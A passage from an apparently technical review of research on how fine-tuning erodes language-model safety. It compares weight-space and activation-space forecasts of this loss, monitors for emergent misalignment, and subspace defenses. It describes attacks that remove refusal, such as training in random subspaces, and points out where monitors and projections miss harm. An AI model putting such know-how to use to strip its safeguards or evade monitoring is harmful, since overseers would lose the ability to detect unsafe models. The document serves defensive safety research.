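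The tables that accompany this test seem to show a different experiment. Their captions describe the projection as "parallel", the study's term for keeping only the part of the update inside the subspace. The scores are consistent with that description, since the models score close to the original chat model at 1% and much closer to the fully tuned one at 99%. Removing 1% of the directions should have left nearly the whole update in place. The evidence on removal therefore comes from the study's plots, and the tables only repeat the result of keeping the directions.

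Subtraction can't recover the missing scores, because the harm from the two parts of an update need not add up to the harm from the whole. A model may keep refusing when either part is applied alone but stop when both are applied together.

### Whether updates occupy the same subspace

The alignment matrix might simply be a poor place to look for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also compare the updates with one another. They choose a share of energy, such as 90%, and take the fewest leading output directions of each update that hold that share. With the $k_1$ directions of one update as the columns of $Q_1$ and the $k_2$ directions of the other as the columns of $Q_2$, the subspace overlap is

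$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. In $d$ dimensions, random subspaces of dimensions $k_1$ and $k_2$ have an expected overlap of $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$. In three dimensions, for example, the plane of the first and second axes and the plane of the first and third axes share one direction out of two, so their overlap is 0.5. Two random planes have an average overlap of 0.67. A raw overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the chance level.

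Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance predicts. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates never had the highest overlap in any layer of any model. If alignment and harmful training acted on one safety subspace in opposite ways, one would expect their updates to overlap most. In the models that Ponkshe and colleagues safety-trained themselves, the safety update overlapped much more with the math update than with the harmful one.

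They interpret the shared directions as a general "learning subspace". For the chat models, at least, the shared directions could instead come from shared training settings, even if the two datasets had opposite effects on refusal. The useful and harmful updates started from the same weights and used the same optimizer and learning rate, while the alignment matrix came from a developer's much longer training.

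Overlap also ignores sign. An update and its reverse have the same singular directions, so their overlap is 1 although their cosine is −1. Ponkshe and colleagues use $-V$ in these comparisons to represent lost alignment, but the minus sign has no effect on the score. A useful and a harmful update with high overlap use the same directions, but they may not move the model the same way along them.

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) ran a test that does take sign into account. For each of eight professional domains, such as medicine and law, they trained one adapter on domain data alone and another on the same data plus safety examples. The difference between the two is the correction that would make the first adapter safe. In Qwen2.5-7B, corrections for different domains had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028. They conclude that no single fixed direction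 can repair every adapter, though they accept that a subspace with several directions might.

Corrections with a small cosine can still share a component. If every correction were the sum of one common part and an unrelated remainder, a cosine of 0.028 would mean that the common part held 2.8% of the energy, far more than expected by chance. The corrections are also noisy measures of safety. An unsafe adapter and its safe partner had a cosine of 0.207, so most of the difference between them could come from ordinary variation between training runs. Comparing pairs of unsafe adapters trained with different random seeds would show how large that variation is.

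### Harmful and harmless prompts in activation space

Ponkshe and colleagues extend the overlap test to hidden states. They ran 5,000 math problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model, and recorded the hidden state at the last generated token. Hidden states from the math problems and the harmful prompts overlapped more than chance, and sometimes more than those from the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. The results were similar for earlier tokens and, in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, when other harmless prompts replaced the math problems. The researchers take this as evidence that activation space has no distinct safety subspace either.

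That conclusion doesn't follow, because two sets of points can fill the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a model produces these hidden states:

| Prompts | Hidden states |
|---|---|
| Harmful | (10, 1) and (−10, 1) |
| Harmless | (10, −1) and (−10, −1) |

The first coordinate holds 99% of the energy in both groups. The groups' subspaces have an overlap of 1 both at an energy share of 90%, where each subspace is the first axis, and at 100%, where each is the whole plane. Yet the sign of the second coordinate correctly identifies every harmful prompt. Subtracting one group's average from the other's finds that direction, and Arditi and colleagues used this method to find the refusal direction.

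The problem is worse with real hidden states, which usually have a large average component that all text shares. Ponkshe and colleagues do not describe removing it. Of their two harmful sets, BeaverTails contains questions, while ToxiGen contains statements about groups of people. Low overlap between the sets may reflect this difference in format.

Methods designed to find a separating direction do find one. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety training shifted the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several weaker ones. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) builds its safety subspace partly from the difference between the average harmful and harmless states, and multiplies that difference by five so that it ranks among the top singular directions. This amplification is needed because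 a ranking by energy can easily miss the direction that matters.

Ponkshe and colleagues make a narrower claim in an appendix than in their conclusion. They accept that researchers can find directions in a fixed model that strongly control refusal, but dispute that these form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training. That is a fair challenge to anyone who computes a subspace once and expects it to work indefinitely. But the overlap test can't settle the matter, because it would miss even a direction that met all of these requirements. A defense may not need to meet them all either. GuardSpace, for example, computes its projector from the model that someone is about to fine-tune.

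### Directions shared across many tasks

Overlap between useful and harmful updates is less surprising if most updates to a model use the same few directions. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues argue that they do in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025). The researchers collected 500 LoRA adapters that other people had trained for different tasks on Mistral-7B, subtracted the average adapter, and looked for the directions in which the adapters varied most. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions captured most of the variation. Adapters projected onto this shared subspace still performed well, including on tasks not used to find it, while those projected onto the remaining directions performed far worse.

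The leftover directions are a weak control because they hold less of the variation by construction. An equal-energy comparison like the one in Ponkshe and colleagues' study would show whether the shared directions are especially useful or simply contain more of each adapter. Other results suggest that the shared subspace leaves out information that some tasks need. When Kaushik and colleagues projected five unseen image classifiers onto 16 shared directions, average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. Training a classifier only within such a subspace gave 90.1% accuracy on flower species, compared with 98.8% for full training. Their theory gives conditions for reliably estimating a shared subspace, but doesn't prove that networks have one.

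If the hypothesis is right, removing the shared directions would disable most fine-tuning, which fits the report that harm and usefulness fall together. Safe and unsafe updates could still be separable, because two adapters in the same 16-dimensional subspace can have opposite coordinates, and the difference between them may lie in the small part that the subspace omits. Kaushik and colleagues do not measure safety in any of their experiments, and they subtract the average adapter first, which could remove from the analysis an effect common to all 500 adapters, such as a general weakening of refusal.

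Harmful fine-tuning can work in a random subspace just as well as useful fine-tuning can. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes an attack that fixes a random input vector $a$ and trains only the output vector $b$, so the update is $ba^{\top}$. The attack succeeded with all eight random vectors tried. A defender who blocks a few known harmful directions therefore leaves an attacker many others. Similarly, freezing one set of weights shifted the damage to another set.

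### What a defender of projection can answer

The attack with random vectors would not work against an ideal version of GuardSpace. To change the response to a harmful prompt, $a$ must have some component along the activations that the prompt produces, and GuardSpace's projector removes that component. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only output directions taken from weight differences, so their results don't apply directly to GuardSpace. *Fora* (2026), which aims to preserve a model's abilities during fine-tuning, gives a general reason to prefer activations, because the leading directions of a weight matrix show where the weights are large, and a given ability may not depend on the weights in those directions. A random projector of the same rank would be the right control for GuardSpace too.

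Another possible answer, which Kim and colleagues point out, is to first remove the part of a safety subspace that ordinary tasks also use. Ponkshe and colleagues used the leading directions without this step. Wei and colleagues included it in their deletion experiments, and their results suggest that it helps. However, what remains may depend on the data, as Li and colleagues found for several methods of locating safety regions. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) instead looks for safety directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features. It uses the features that differ between safe and unsafe behavior to set an adapter's starting directions.

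Showing that a proposed safety subspace is small is not enough. *SafeAnchor* (2026) computes a Fisher information matrix for LoRA weights from safety examples, finds that its eigenvalues fall steeply, and takes this as confirmation that safety occupies a low-rank subspace. As with Turbal and colleagues' eigenvalues, that conclusion needs a comparison with data unrelated to safety.

The best evidence for a defender is that direction matters even when size is held fixed. Arazzi and colleagues trained several networks to convert unsafe adapters into safe ones, and compared each network's correction with the one that would have reproduced the safe adapter. Two of the networks made corrections of nearly equal size, but one network's corrections were slightly closer to the target direction, with a cosine of 0.10 instead of 0.07. Its attack success rate was 19 to 23 points lower, with no extra loss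 of domain knowledge. Across 16 combinations of model and network, corrections closer to the target direction went with lower attack success (a correlation of −0.51), and controlling for size hardly changed this. Sixteen cases are few, and these corrections come from learned networks, not projections, but the results are hard to explain if only the size of the change matters.

The same researchers reran CSULoRA on chat models and found that it lowered attack success only from 54.1% to 43.6%, a far smaller drop than in the CSULoRA paper. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues cite an earlier version of Ponkshe and colleagues' study when discussing CSULoRA's limitations, but report no random-subspace control. Because CSULoRA edits adapters after training, this control would be easy to run by replacing its two projectors with random ones of the same rank and leaving the rest of the method unchanged.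 If energy is spread as evenly in LoRA updates as Ponkshe and colleagues found in full fine-tuning, both versions would shrink the update by about the same amount, and any difference in safety would come from the alignment directions.

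## Forecasting safety loss from weights and from activations

Ponkshe and colleagues studied what happens when someone edits an update. Forecasting requires less than editing does, because a direction only has to align more closely with updates that damage safety than with updates that don't. A subspace that fails as a repair tool could therefore still help predict safety loss.

A warning of safety loss could help a developer choose data before training, decide when to stop during training, or decide whether to release the model afterward. Weight measures have their best results before training, and activation measures have theirs during training. Neither did well on finished models collected from the internet. Few studies test both kinds of measure in the same way, so these results don't establish which kind is better.

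### Before training, from the data

Wang and colleagues' method, SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), scores each training example by the direction in which it would push the weights. SQSD needs two reference directions. The danger direction is the weight change from training the model on 3,000 unsafe answers from either the Aegis or the BeaverTails dataset. The safety direction is the weight change from training the model to prefer the safer of two answers.

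For a training example $z$, one gradient step on the LoRA factors changes a weight matrix by approximately

$$\Delta W(z) \approx -\eta\left(B_0\, \nabla_A L + \nabla_B L\, A_0\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the factors before the step. SQSD scales this update to length one and subtracts its projection onto the safety direction from its projection onto the danger direction:

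$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \left\langle \frac{\Delta W(z)}{\lVert \Delta W(z)\rVert},\ \hat V_{\text{danger}} - \hat V_{\text{safety}} \right\rangle$$

The final score is the sum over all adapted matrices. Suppose the danger direction is $(1, 0)$ and the safety direction is $(0, 1)$. An example that pushes the weights by $(3, -4)$ becomes $(0.6, -0.8)$ after scaling and scores 1.4, while one that pushes them by $(4, 3)$ scores only 0.2. Doubling either push does not change its score.

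The scores depend on the weights at which the gradient step starts. Wang and colleagues look for starting weights where small changes strongly affect safety, such as a checkpoint partway through an earlier fine-tuning run. The forecast can therefore require some training, even though it is made before the fine-tuning it predicts.

To test the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in Dolly and Alpaca, took five groups of 1,000 from the riskiest to the safest, and trained a separate model on each group. If the ranking is good, the attack success rate should fall steadily from the first group to the last. A random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of putting the five rates in that order. SQSD's ranking produced it in 10 of 12 settings. The table averages the results over three models and two datasets.

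| Method | What it uses | Average gap in attack success, riskiest minus safest group | Steady decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, BeaverTails direction | Weight updates | 55 points | 5 of 6 |
| SQSD, Aegis direction | Weight updates | 44 points | 5 of 6 |
| Reward model | The text itself | 44 points | 1 of 6 |
| Layer-Aware Representation Filtering | Activations | 34 points | 0 of 6 |
| Bi-Anchor, gradient version | Gradients | 7 points | 1 of 6 |
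| Bi-Anchor, activation version | Activations | 1 point | 0 of 6 |

SQSD is the best of these methods at ranking a whole dataset. Its lead is smaller for discarding only the worst examples, because a reward model that rates the text's safety does about as well as the Aegis version of SQSD. On Qwen3-8B and Dolly, Layer-Aware Representation Filtering had the largest gap in attack success between its riskiest group (84%) and its safest (1%), but it had no predictive value on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The activation methods therefore look unreliable across models, although none of them is a persona vector or a refusal direction.

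SQSD clearly depends on the direction of the updates. When Wang and colleagues stopped scaling the updates to length one, the gap on Qwen3-8B and Dolly shrank from 69 points to 13 and the steady decline disappeared. Without the scaling, short answers scored higher even when they did little harm, because they tend to produce larger updates. But the scaling controls only for the size of the single step used in scoring. The models trained on the riskiest groups may also have moved farther in total, and the comparison doesn't include the size of their finished updates.

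The rankings also transfer to other models. Scores computed on Llama-3.1-8B produced a steady decline from 43% to 2% on Qwen3-8B, and scores from Qwen3-8B worked on versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters. A developer could therefore score data on a small model before training a large one. The transfer from Llama to Qwen also suggests that much of the risk lies in recognizable features of the text, since the two model families don't share a weight space.

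Wang and colleagues' own derivation points to a simpler measure. To first order, the overlap between an example's update and the danger direction is proportional to

$$L(z, \theta_0) - L(z, \theta_{\text{danger}})$$

which is how much more likely the harmful model finds the example than the original model does. Anyone who has trained the harmful model can compute this difference directly, without gradients or projections. If it ranked the examples as well as SQSD does, the weight geometry would explain the score but wouldn't be necessary for computing it.

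Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also uses a first training step, but to compare test prompts. Each prompt has a misaligned answer and an aligned one, and the margin $M_i$ is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. If $u_D$ is the direction of the first Adam step on dataset $D$, the forecast for prompt $i$ is

$$R_i = \langle \nabla M_i,\ u_D \rangle$$

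A positive value means the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely. Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by the same amount, so differences in step size between datasets can't explain differences in $R_i$.

Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and, separately, on the same code presented as educational material. Across 75 groups of prompts, the forecast correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how much the margins later changed. The relationship was present at step 20 and held until the last measurement, at step 375.

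Most of this correlation reflects how easily each prompt's margin moves, regardless of the training data. The forecasts for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 and differed by only about 7%. For example, if three prompts had forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 for insecure code and 9.3, 18.6 and 27.9 for educational code, both sets could rank the prompts perfectly, but the forecasts would barely distinguish the datasets.

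The small difference in forecasts between datasets didn't predict behavior either. The forecast rated insecure code as slightly worse than the educational version, but models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version. After adjusting for size, a step on harmless chat scored higher than a step on insecure code. The forecast is therefore little help in choosing training data, though it is useful for choosing which questions to ask a model.

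Activations can also identify vulnerable prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded hidden states on the evaluation prompts before any narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict how aligned the answers would be afterward. Hidden states from the pretrained model, which had no chat training, also predicted this.

Any of these forecasts should also beat low-compute predictions based on behavior. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show each of 24 traits and measured how their other traits changed. Some of the side effects were directly relevant to safety. For example, training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

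Instructing a model to show a trait predicted the side effects of fine-tuning with a rank correlation of 0.58. Results from fine-tuning other models predicted them better, at 0.71, and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted them less well from descriptions of the experiment, at about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues also found that models change in some of the same ways whichever trait they learn. A forecast can therefore look accurate by predicting these shared changes, much as Nadaf's forecast predicts which prompts move easily.

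### During training

Once training is under way, a developer can measure the update that has built up so far. Wang and colleagues project it onto the danger direction:

$$p(t) = \langle \Delta\theta_t,\ \hat V_{\text{danger}} \rangle = \lVert \Delta\theta_t \rVert \cos\varphi_t$$

where $\varphi_t$ is the angle between the update and that direction. In their Qwen3-8B run on Dolly, most of the safety loss came only after this projection had reached about 6 and its growth had slowed. The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero throughout, so the loss of safety did not appear as movement backward along the path of safety training.

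The delay could make the measure useful, since an alarm set at 6 would have gone off before most of the safety loss. But a developer would need to know the right level in advance, and it may differ between models. Llama-2-7B-Chat showed a similar delay, whereas the safety of Llama-3.1-8B fell more evenly on Alpaca. Wang and colleagues show that the drift accompanies safety loss in all six combinations of model and dataset, but they don't test a fixed alarm level on new runs.

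The projection also grows with the length of the update. At a cosine of 0.1, an update of length 20 has a projection of 2, and one of length 40 has a projection of 4. When Wang and colleagues increased the Alpaca data for Qwen3-8B from 3,000 to 50,000 examples, the final projection rose from about 8 to 12 and the safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3. More data also meant more training steps, so the length of the update might have correlated with safety just as well.

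Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and predict changes in a model's character from its activations. A persona vector is the difference between the model's average hidden states when it shows a trait, such as being evil, and when it doesn't. To track the trait during fine-tuning, one measures how far the hidden states have moved along this vector.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, come closest to directly comparing weights with activations. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA and tested them for emergent misalignment every ten steps. Their own monitor uses seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They obtain these directions by giving the original model contrasting system prompts. At each checkpoint, they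 average the hidden states over 115 neutral prompts and record how far the average has moved along each direction.

For each model, they fitted a predictor on four training datasets and tested it on three others. This gave 468 test checkpoints from 36 training runs. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned, and 217 were dangerous by this definition. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a dangerous checkpoint gets a higher score than a safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

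| Measure | Source | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Activations | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Size of the shift in hidden states | Activations | 0.959 | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | Activations | 0.939 | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Update size in each layer | Weights | 0.937 | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Training loss | Neither | 0.763 | 47.0% | 15.9% |
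| Total update size | Weights | 0.760 | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The persona vector was no better overall than a list of update sizes, one for each layer. It missed fewer dangerous checkpoints but raised more false alarms. The plain size of the shift in hidden states had a higher AUROC than either, though it missed nearly a quarter of the dangerous checkpoints. With only 36 independent runs, most of these differences are uncertain. The persona vector's false-alarm rate, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 42%.

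The seven directions were much more accurate, but only with a flexible predictor. Their figures in the table come from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With ridge regression, which is nearly a straight-line fit, the seven directions had an AUROC of 0.936 and missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints, almost the same as the result for layer-by-layer update sizes, which also used ridge regression.

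The trait directions still missed far fewer dangerous checkpoints than random or style directions did. With a random forest, seven random directions in activation space missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven style directions, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9%. The random directions are the activation equivalent of a random-subspace control.

Nghiem and colleagues' comparison is less fair to weights than to activations. It tests directions in activations but only sizes in weights, omitting weight-space directions such as Wang and colleagues' danger direction. They also chose a separate learning rate for each combination of model and dataset, which affects the size of the update. A poor score for total update size is therefore weak evidence against weight measures in general.

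To separate harm from ordinary change, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on prompts about extreme sports, paired with either dangerous advice or harmless answers. In Llama, harmless training moved the hidden states 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the monitor's predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. It must therefore respond to more than how far the hidden states move, although the experiment didn't control for the size of the weight updates.

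The monitor mostly detects harm that has already appeared. In four of 24 dangerous runs, it crossed its threshold before the behavior did. In 16 they crossed at the same checkpoint, and in the other four the monitor crossed later. It can still save a developer from running a full behavioral test every ten steps.

The monitor also needs calibration for each new setting. The random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to Qwen 2.5 14B without recalibration, and refitting it on that model reduced the share missed to 16.4%. Monitors fitted on LoRA runs still ranked fully fine-tuned models well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but missed more than a fifth of the dangerous ones at the old threshold.

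### After training, from the finished update

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, the February version of the curvature theory, propose an Overlap Score for finished updates. They flatten the change in each weight matrix, compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection $R$, and compute

$$\text{OS} = x^{\top} F x, \qquad x = R\,\operatorname{vec}(\Delta W)$$

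Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for safe responses, compressed in the same way. The score is high when the update moves the weights in directions that strongly affect those responses.

They computed it for two small models fine-tuned on seven datasets. The harmfulness scores below are on a 1-to-5 scale and come from full fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 1.24 and Llama scored 1.11.

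| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Overlap Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | Low |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | Low |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | Low |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen for risky gradients | 3.68 | 3.70 | Not clearly higher |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | High |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | High |
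| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | High |

Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score separates the harmful and bad-advice datasets from the benign ones, except for the selected Alpaca examples. This exception matters because the two Alpaca sets are the best-matched pair in the experiment. They come from the same collection and have the same number of examples, yet fine-tuning Llama on one produced a harmfulness score of 1.76 and on the other 3.70. A measure of direction should be most useful for such a pair, but the Overlap Score doesn't clearly distinguish them.

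Update size could explain the Overlap Score's successes. Doubling an update quadruples its score, so a dataset that moves the model farther will tend to score higher even if its direction is no worse. Springer and colleagues don't compare the score with $\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2$, the squared size of the update. Another concern is that GSM8K scores among the safe datasets for Qwen, even though training on it left the model almost as harmful as training on the bad advice did.

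Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new strong directions into the weights, which makes the Fisher matrix from before training a poor guide. This seriously limits the score's use as a weight measure because many developers fine-tune with LoRA. SQSD's rankings carried over from LoRA to full fine-tuning, but they rank data rather than finished updates.

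Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited 20 public checkpoints from four model families. They extracted a refusal direction from each checkpoint and took its cosine with the refusal direction of the matching chat model. They also measured weight drift in one feed-forward matrix at the same middle layer:

$$\delta_W = 100 \cdot \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

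The cosines ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 and the weight drift from 0.0% to 18.3%, but neither predicted degradation well. Across all 20 checkpoints, the cosine's rank correlation with degradation was no stronger than about 0.3. Han and Takahashi don't report the correlation for weight drift, but it is about 0.36 when calculated from their figures. With 20 checkpoints, a correlation needs to exceed roughly 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

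The audit's measure of degradation is much broader than safety. It averages changes in harmful compliance, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests and general ability. For the 12 smaller checkpoints, the audit also gives separate safety scores. These correlate with weight drift at about 0.6 and with the cosine at about −0.5, so both look more promising against these scores than against the broader average.

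Most of that apparent success comes from three Llama checkpoints with exactly the same drift of 18.3%. One is the base model, so the other two probably started from the base model and never had the chat model's safety training. Without these three, the correlations are about 0.2 for weight drift and 0.1 for the cosine. Both measures can apparently distinguish a chat model from a base model, which is much easier than estimating how much safety a fine-tuned chat model has lost.

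Both measurements can miss a loss of safety. One Qwen model had a cosine of 1.00 and no measurable weight drift even though its makers had trained it to accept jailbreaks. They had changed only layers 48 to 63, and Han and Takahashi measured both quantities at layer 28. A Llama model also had a cosine of 1.00 after someone had deliberately removed its refusal behavior. Among the smaller checkpoints, the refusal direction had turned most in a Qwen model with a cosine of 0.71, but that model was 18 points safer than the original, so a change in the refusal direction can accompany either more refusal or less.

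The cosine also doesn't measure how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are along the refusal direction. If training reduced that separation from 10 units to 4 without changing the direction, the cosine would still be 1.00. Cao and colleagues measured the separation along the original direction and found that it was much better preserved in models that kept refusing. Han and Takahashi's figures also include a measure of separation, but it predicts safety loss no better than the cosine in their collection, with a correlation of about −0.27.

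Noise in the behavioral scores may be part of the problem. Han and Takahashi used three judge models, and all three agreed on only 22% of answers. Cao and colleagues also had a more uniform collection, since they trained all their models themselves on harmless data. Public checkpoints vary in method, purpose and starting point, so a measure that works in a controlled experiment can fail on them.

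In the smaller checkpoints, the weight updates overlapped with the original refusal direction about as much as expected by chance. Projecting $\Delta W$ onto that direction would therefore have detected little, even in models where the activation direction had turned sharply. A layer's hidden states depend on all earlier layers, so they can change a lot along a direction even if no single weight update is strongly aligned with it.

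*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses both weights and activations. It takes the strongest output directions of the weight difference after fine-tuning, then monitors hidden states along them as the model runs to detect whether a particular prompt uses what the model learned. This method doesn't require choosing a safety direction in advance, but a strong direction in the update may just as easily reflect the new task.

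### What a fair contest would require

The studies differ too much for their headline numbers to show whether weights or activations forecast safety loss better. Nadaf's correlation of 0.8 was calculated across prompts within one model, while an AUROC of 0.94 was calculated across checkpoints, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

| Forecast | Source | Evidence | New models | Update size |
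|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | Weights | 12 rankings, with five trained models each | Rankings transfer | Controlled in scoring, not in the finished models |
| Nadaf's first step | Weights | 75 prompt groups, one model | Not tested | Equal for all datasets at the first step |
| Seven trait directions | Activations | 36 test runs, four models | Often needs recalibration | Compared, but not matched |
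| Overlap Score | Weights | Seven datasets, two models | Not tested | Not controlled |
| Refusal-direction cosine | Activations | 20 public checkpoints | Weak across four families | Measured separately |

A fair comparison would compute both kinds of score on the same checkpoints and derive both directions from the same data. For example, one could train a copy of each model on a few thousand harmful answers, then use the change in its weights as the danger direction and the average change in its hidden states as the matching activation direction. Any difference in accuracy would then be easier to attribute to the choice between weights and activations.

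The analysis would also need to include the size of the update:

$$\text{safety loss} = a + b\log\lVert\Delta W\rVert + c\,s_W + d\,s_A$$

Here $s_W$ is the cosine between the update and the danger direction, and $s_A$ is the shift in hidden states along the activation direction. If the coefficient $c$ on $s_W$ is close to zero, the weight-space direction adds little to a forecast that already uses update size and activations. The same is true of the activation direction if its coefficient $d$ is close to zero. The activation score needs the control for update size as much as the weight score does, because larger updates usually shift hidden states more.

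Regression can't fully separate the effect of an update's size from that of its direction when the two change together during training. A more direct test would rescale the final updates to the same size, measure the safety of the resulting models, and recompute both scores. If direction still predicted which models were unsafe, it would provide information that size alone does not.

The test should compare training runs rather than individual checkpoints, because 13 checkpoints from one run are far from independent. It should hold out whole models and datasets, and include both LoRA and full fine-tuning. It should also include harmless data that weakens refusal, since a test of only harmless math and openly bad advice is too easy. Cao and colleagues' collection would be a good starting point, because harmless training weakened refusal in many but not all of their models.

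Evaluations should compare both scores with direct behavioral tests that use the same amount of compute. After training, anyone with the model can send it a few hundred harmful prompts and count the refusals. A geometric score is most useful when that test would come too late, as when choosing training data, or would take too much compute to repeat, as when monitoring every checkpoint of a long run.

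## The same direction constrained in weights and in activations

Han and Takahashi found that a refusal direction could turn sharply in a model's activations even when the weight updates overlapped with it no more than expected by chance. Nadaf found a similar mismatch by intervening during training. Keeping a small subspace out of the model's activations prevented emergent misalignment, but keeping the weight updates out of it had almost no effect. This is the closest any study comes to directly comparing the two approaches, although the interventions differ in more than where they act.

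### Removing a persona subspace during training

Nadaf built the subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model wrote answers under a neutral system prompt, and Nadaf then ran each answer through it twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. Because the answer was identical in both runs, any difference in the hidden states had to come from the prompts. At each of layers 18, 24 and 30, the persona subspace consisted of up to four directions that best captured these differences. Similar subspaces built separately for medicine, finance, sports and code had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

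With these directions as the columns of $Q$, the activation intervention replaced every hidden state at the three layers with

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned.

The weight intervention applied LoRA only to the two types of matrix that write to the running hidden state. In $\Delta W = BA$, the columns of $B$ determine which output directions the update can use. At every step, the intervention replaced the gradient of $B$ with $(I - UU^{\top})\nabla B$, where the columns of $U$ are the persona directions from all three layers.

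In the table, "bad financial advice" is the share of answers to financial questions that showed the behavior in the training data.

| Intervention during training | Matrix types trained | Misaligned answers | Bad financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Seven | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | Seven | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | Seven | 27.5% | 89.4% |
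| None | Two | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona subspace removed from the gradient | Two | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only the persona subspace kept in the gradient | Two | 11.5% | 50.7% |

The activation result held in several variations. After a second pass over the data, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.02% with the projection and 25.3% without it. When the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, the rates were 0.0% and 25.9%. Adding the leading persona direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers while nearly all the text stayed coherent.

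Removing the subspace had much less effect once the model was already misaligned. Doing so while the model generated its answers lowered the misalignment rate only from 27.9% to 17.7%. The subspace is therefore more important for acquiring the misalignment than for expressing it, unless the intervention is simply weaker during generation.

In the last row of the table, updates were confined to the persona subspace, which had at most 12 of the 5,120 output directions (0.23%). These updates still produced 43% as much misalignment as unrestricted updates to the same matrices. Weight changes along the persona directions can apparently cause misalignment, even though training can produce just as much without them. A run confined to 12 random directions would show whether the persona directions are unusual in causing this much misalignment.

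### How an update can avoid a direction and still change it

Let $r$ be a protected direction, and suppose fine-tuning changes a layer's input from $h_0$ to $h_0 + \Delta h$. The output then changes by

$$\Delta y = (W_0 + \Delta W)(h_0 + \Delta h) - W_0h_0 = W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W(h_0 + \Delta h)$$

If the update has no output along $r$, so that $r^{\top}\Delta W = 0$, the last term drops out when we look along that direction:

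$$r^{\top}\Delta y = r^{\top}W_0\,\Delta h$$

The original weights can still move the output along $r$ whenever earlier layers change the input to those weights. This equation is exact for changes of any size.

For example, take $r = (1, 0)$ and

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the input $(1, 0)$, the output along $r$ is 1. The constraint forbids any change to the top row of the matrix, but if training changes an earlier layer so that the input becomes $(1, 0.5)$, the output along $r$ doubles to $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. The earlier layer also obeys the constraint, because its contribution, $(0, 0.5)$, has no component along $r$.

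An activation projection would remove the whole component of 2, regardless of which weights produced it. A weight edit can do the same if it applies to the whole matrix rather than only the update, as did the edit Arditi and colleagues used to disable refusal. The important difference in this example is between removing a component entirely and only limiting how training can change it.

The activation intervention in Nadaf's experiment was stronger than the weight intervention. It removed the persona component that the original model already had, along with anything training added, and it blocked gradients from flowing back through the persona directions. The weight intervention left the original component in place and blocked only one of the ways training could change it. A better-matched activation intervention would hold the component at its original value for each prompt instead of setting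 it to zero.

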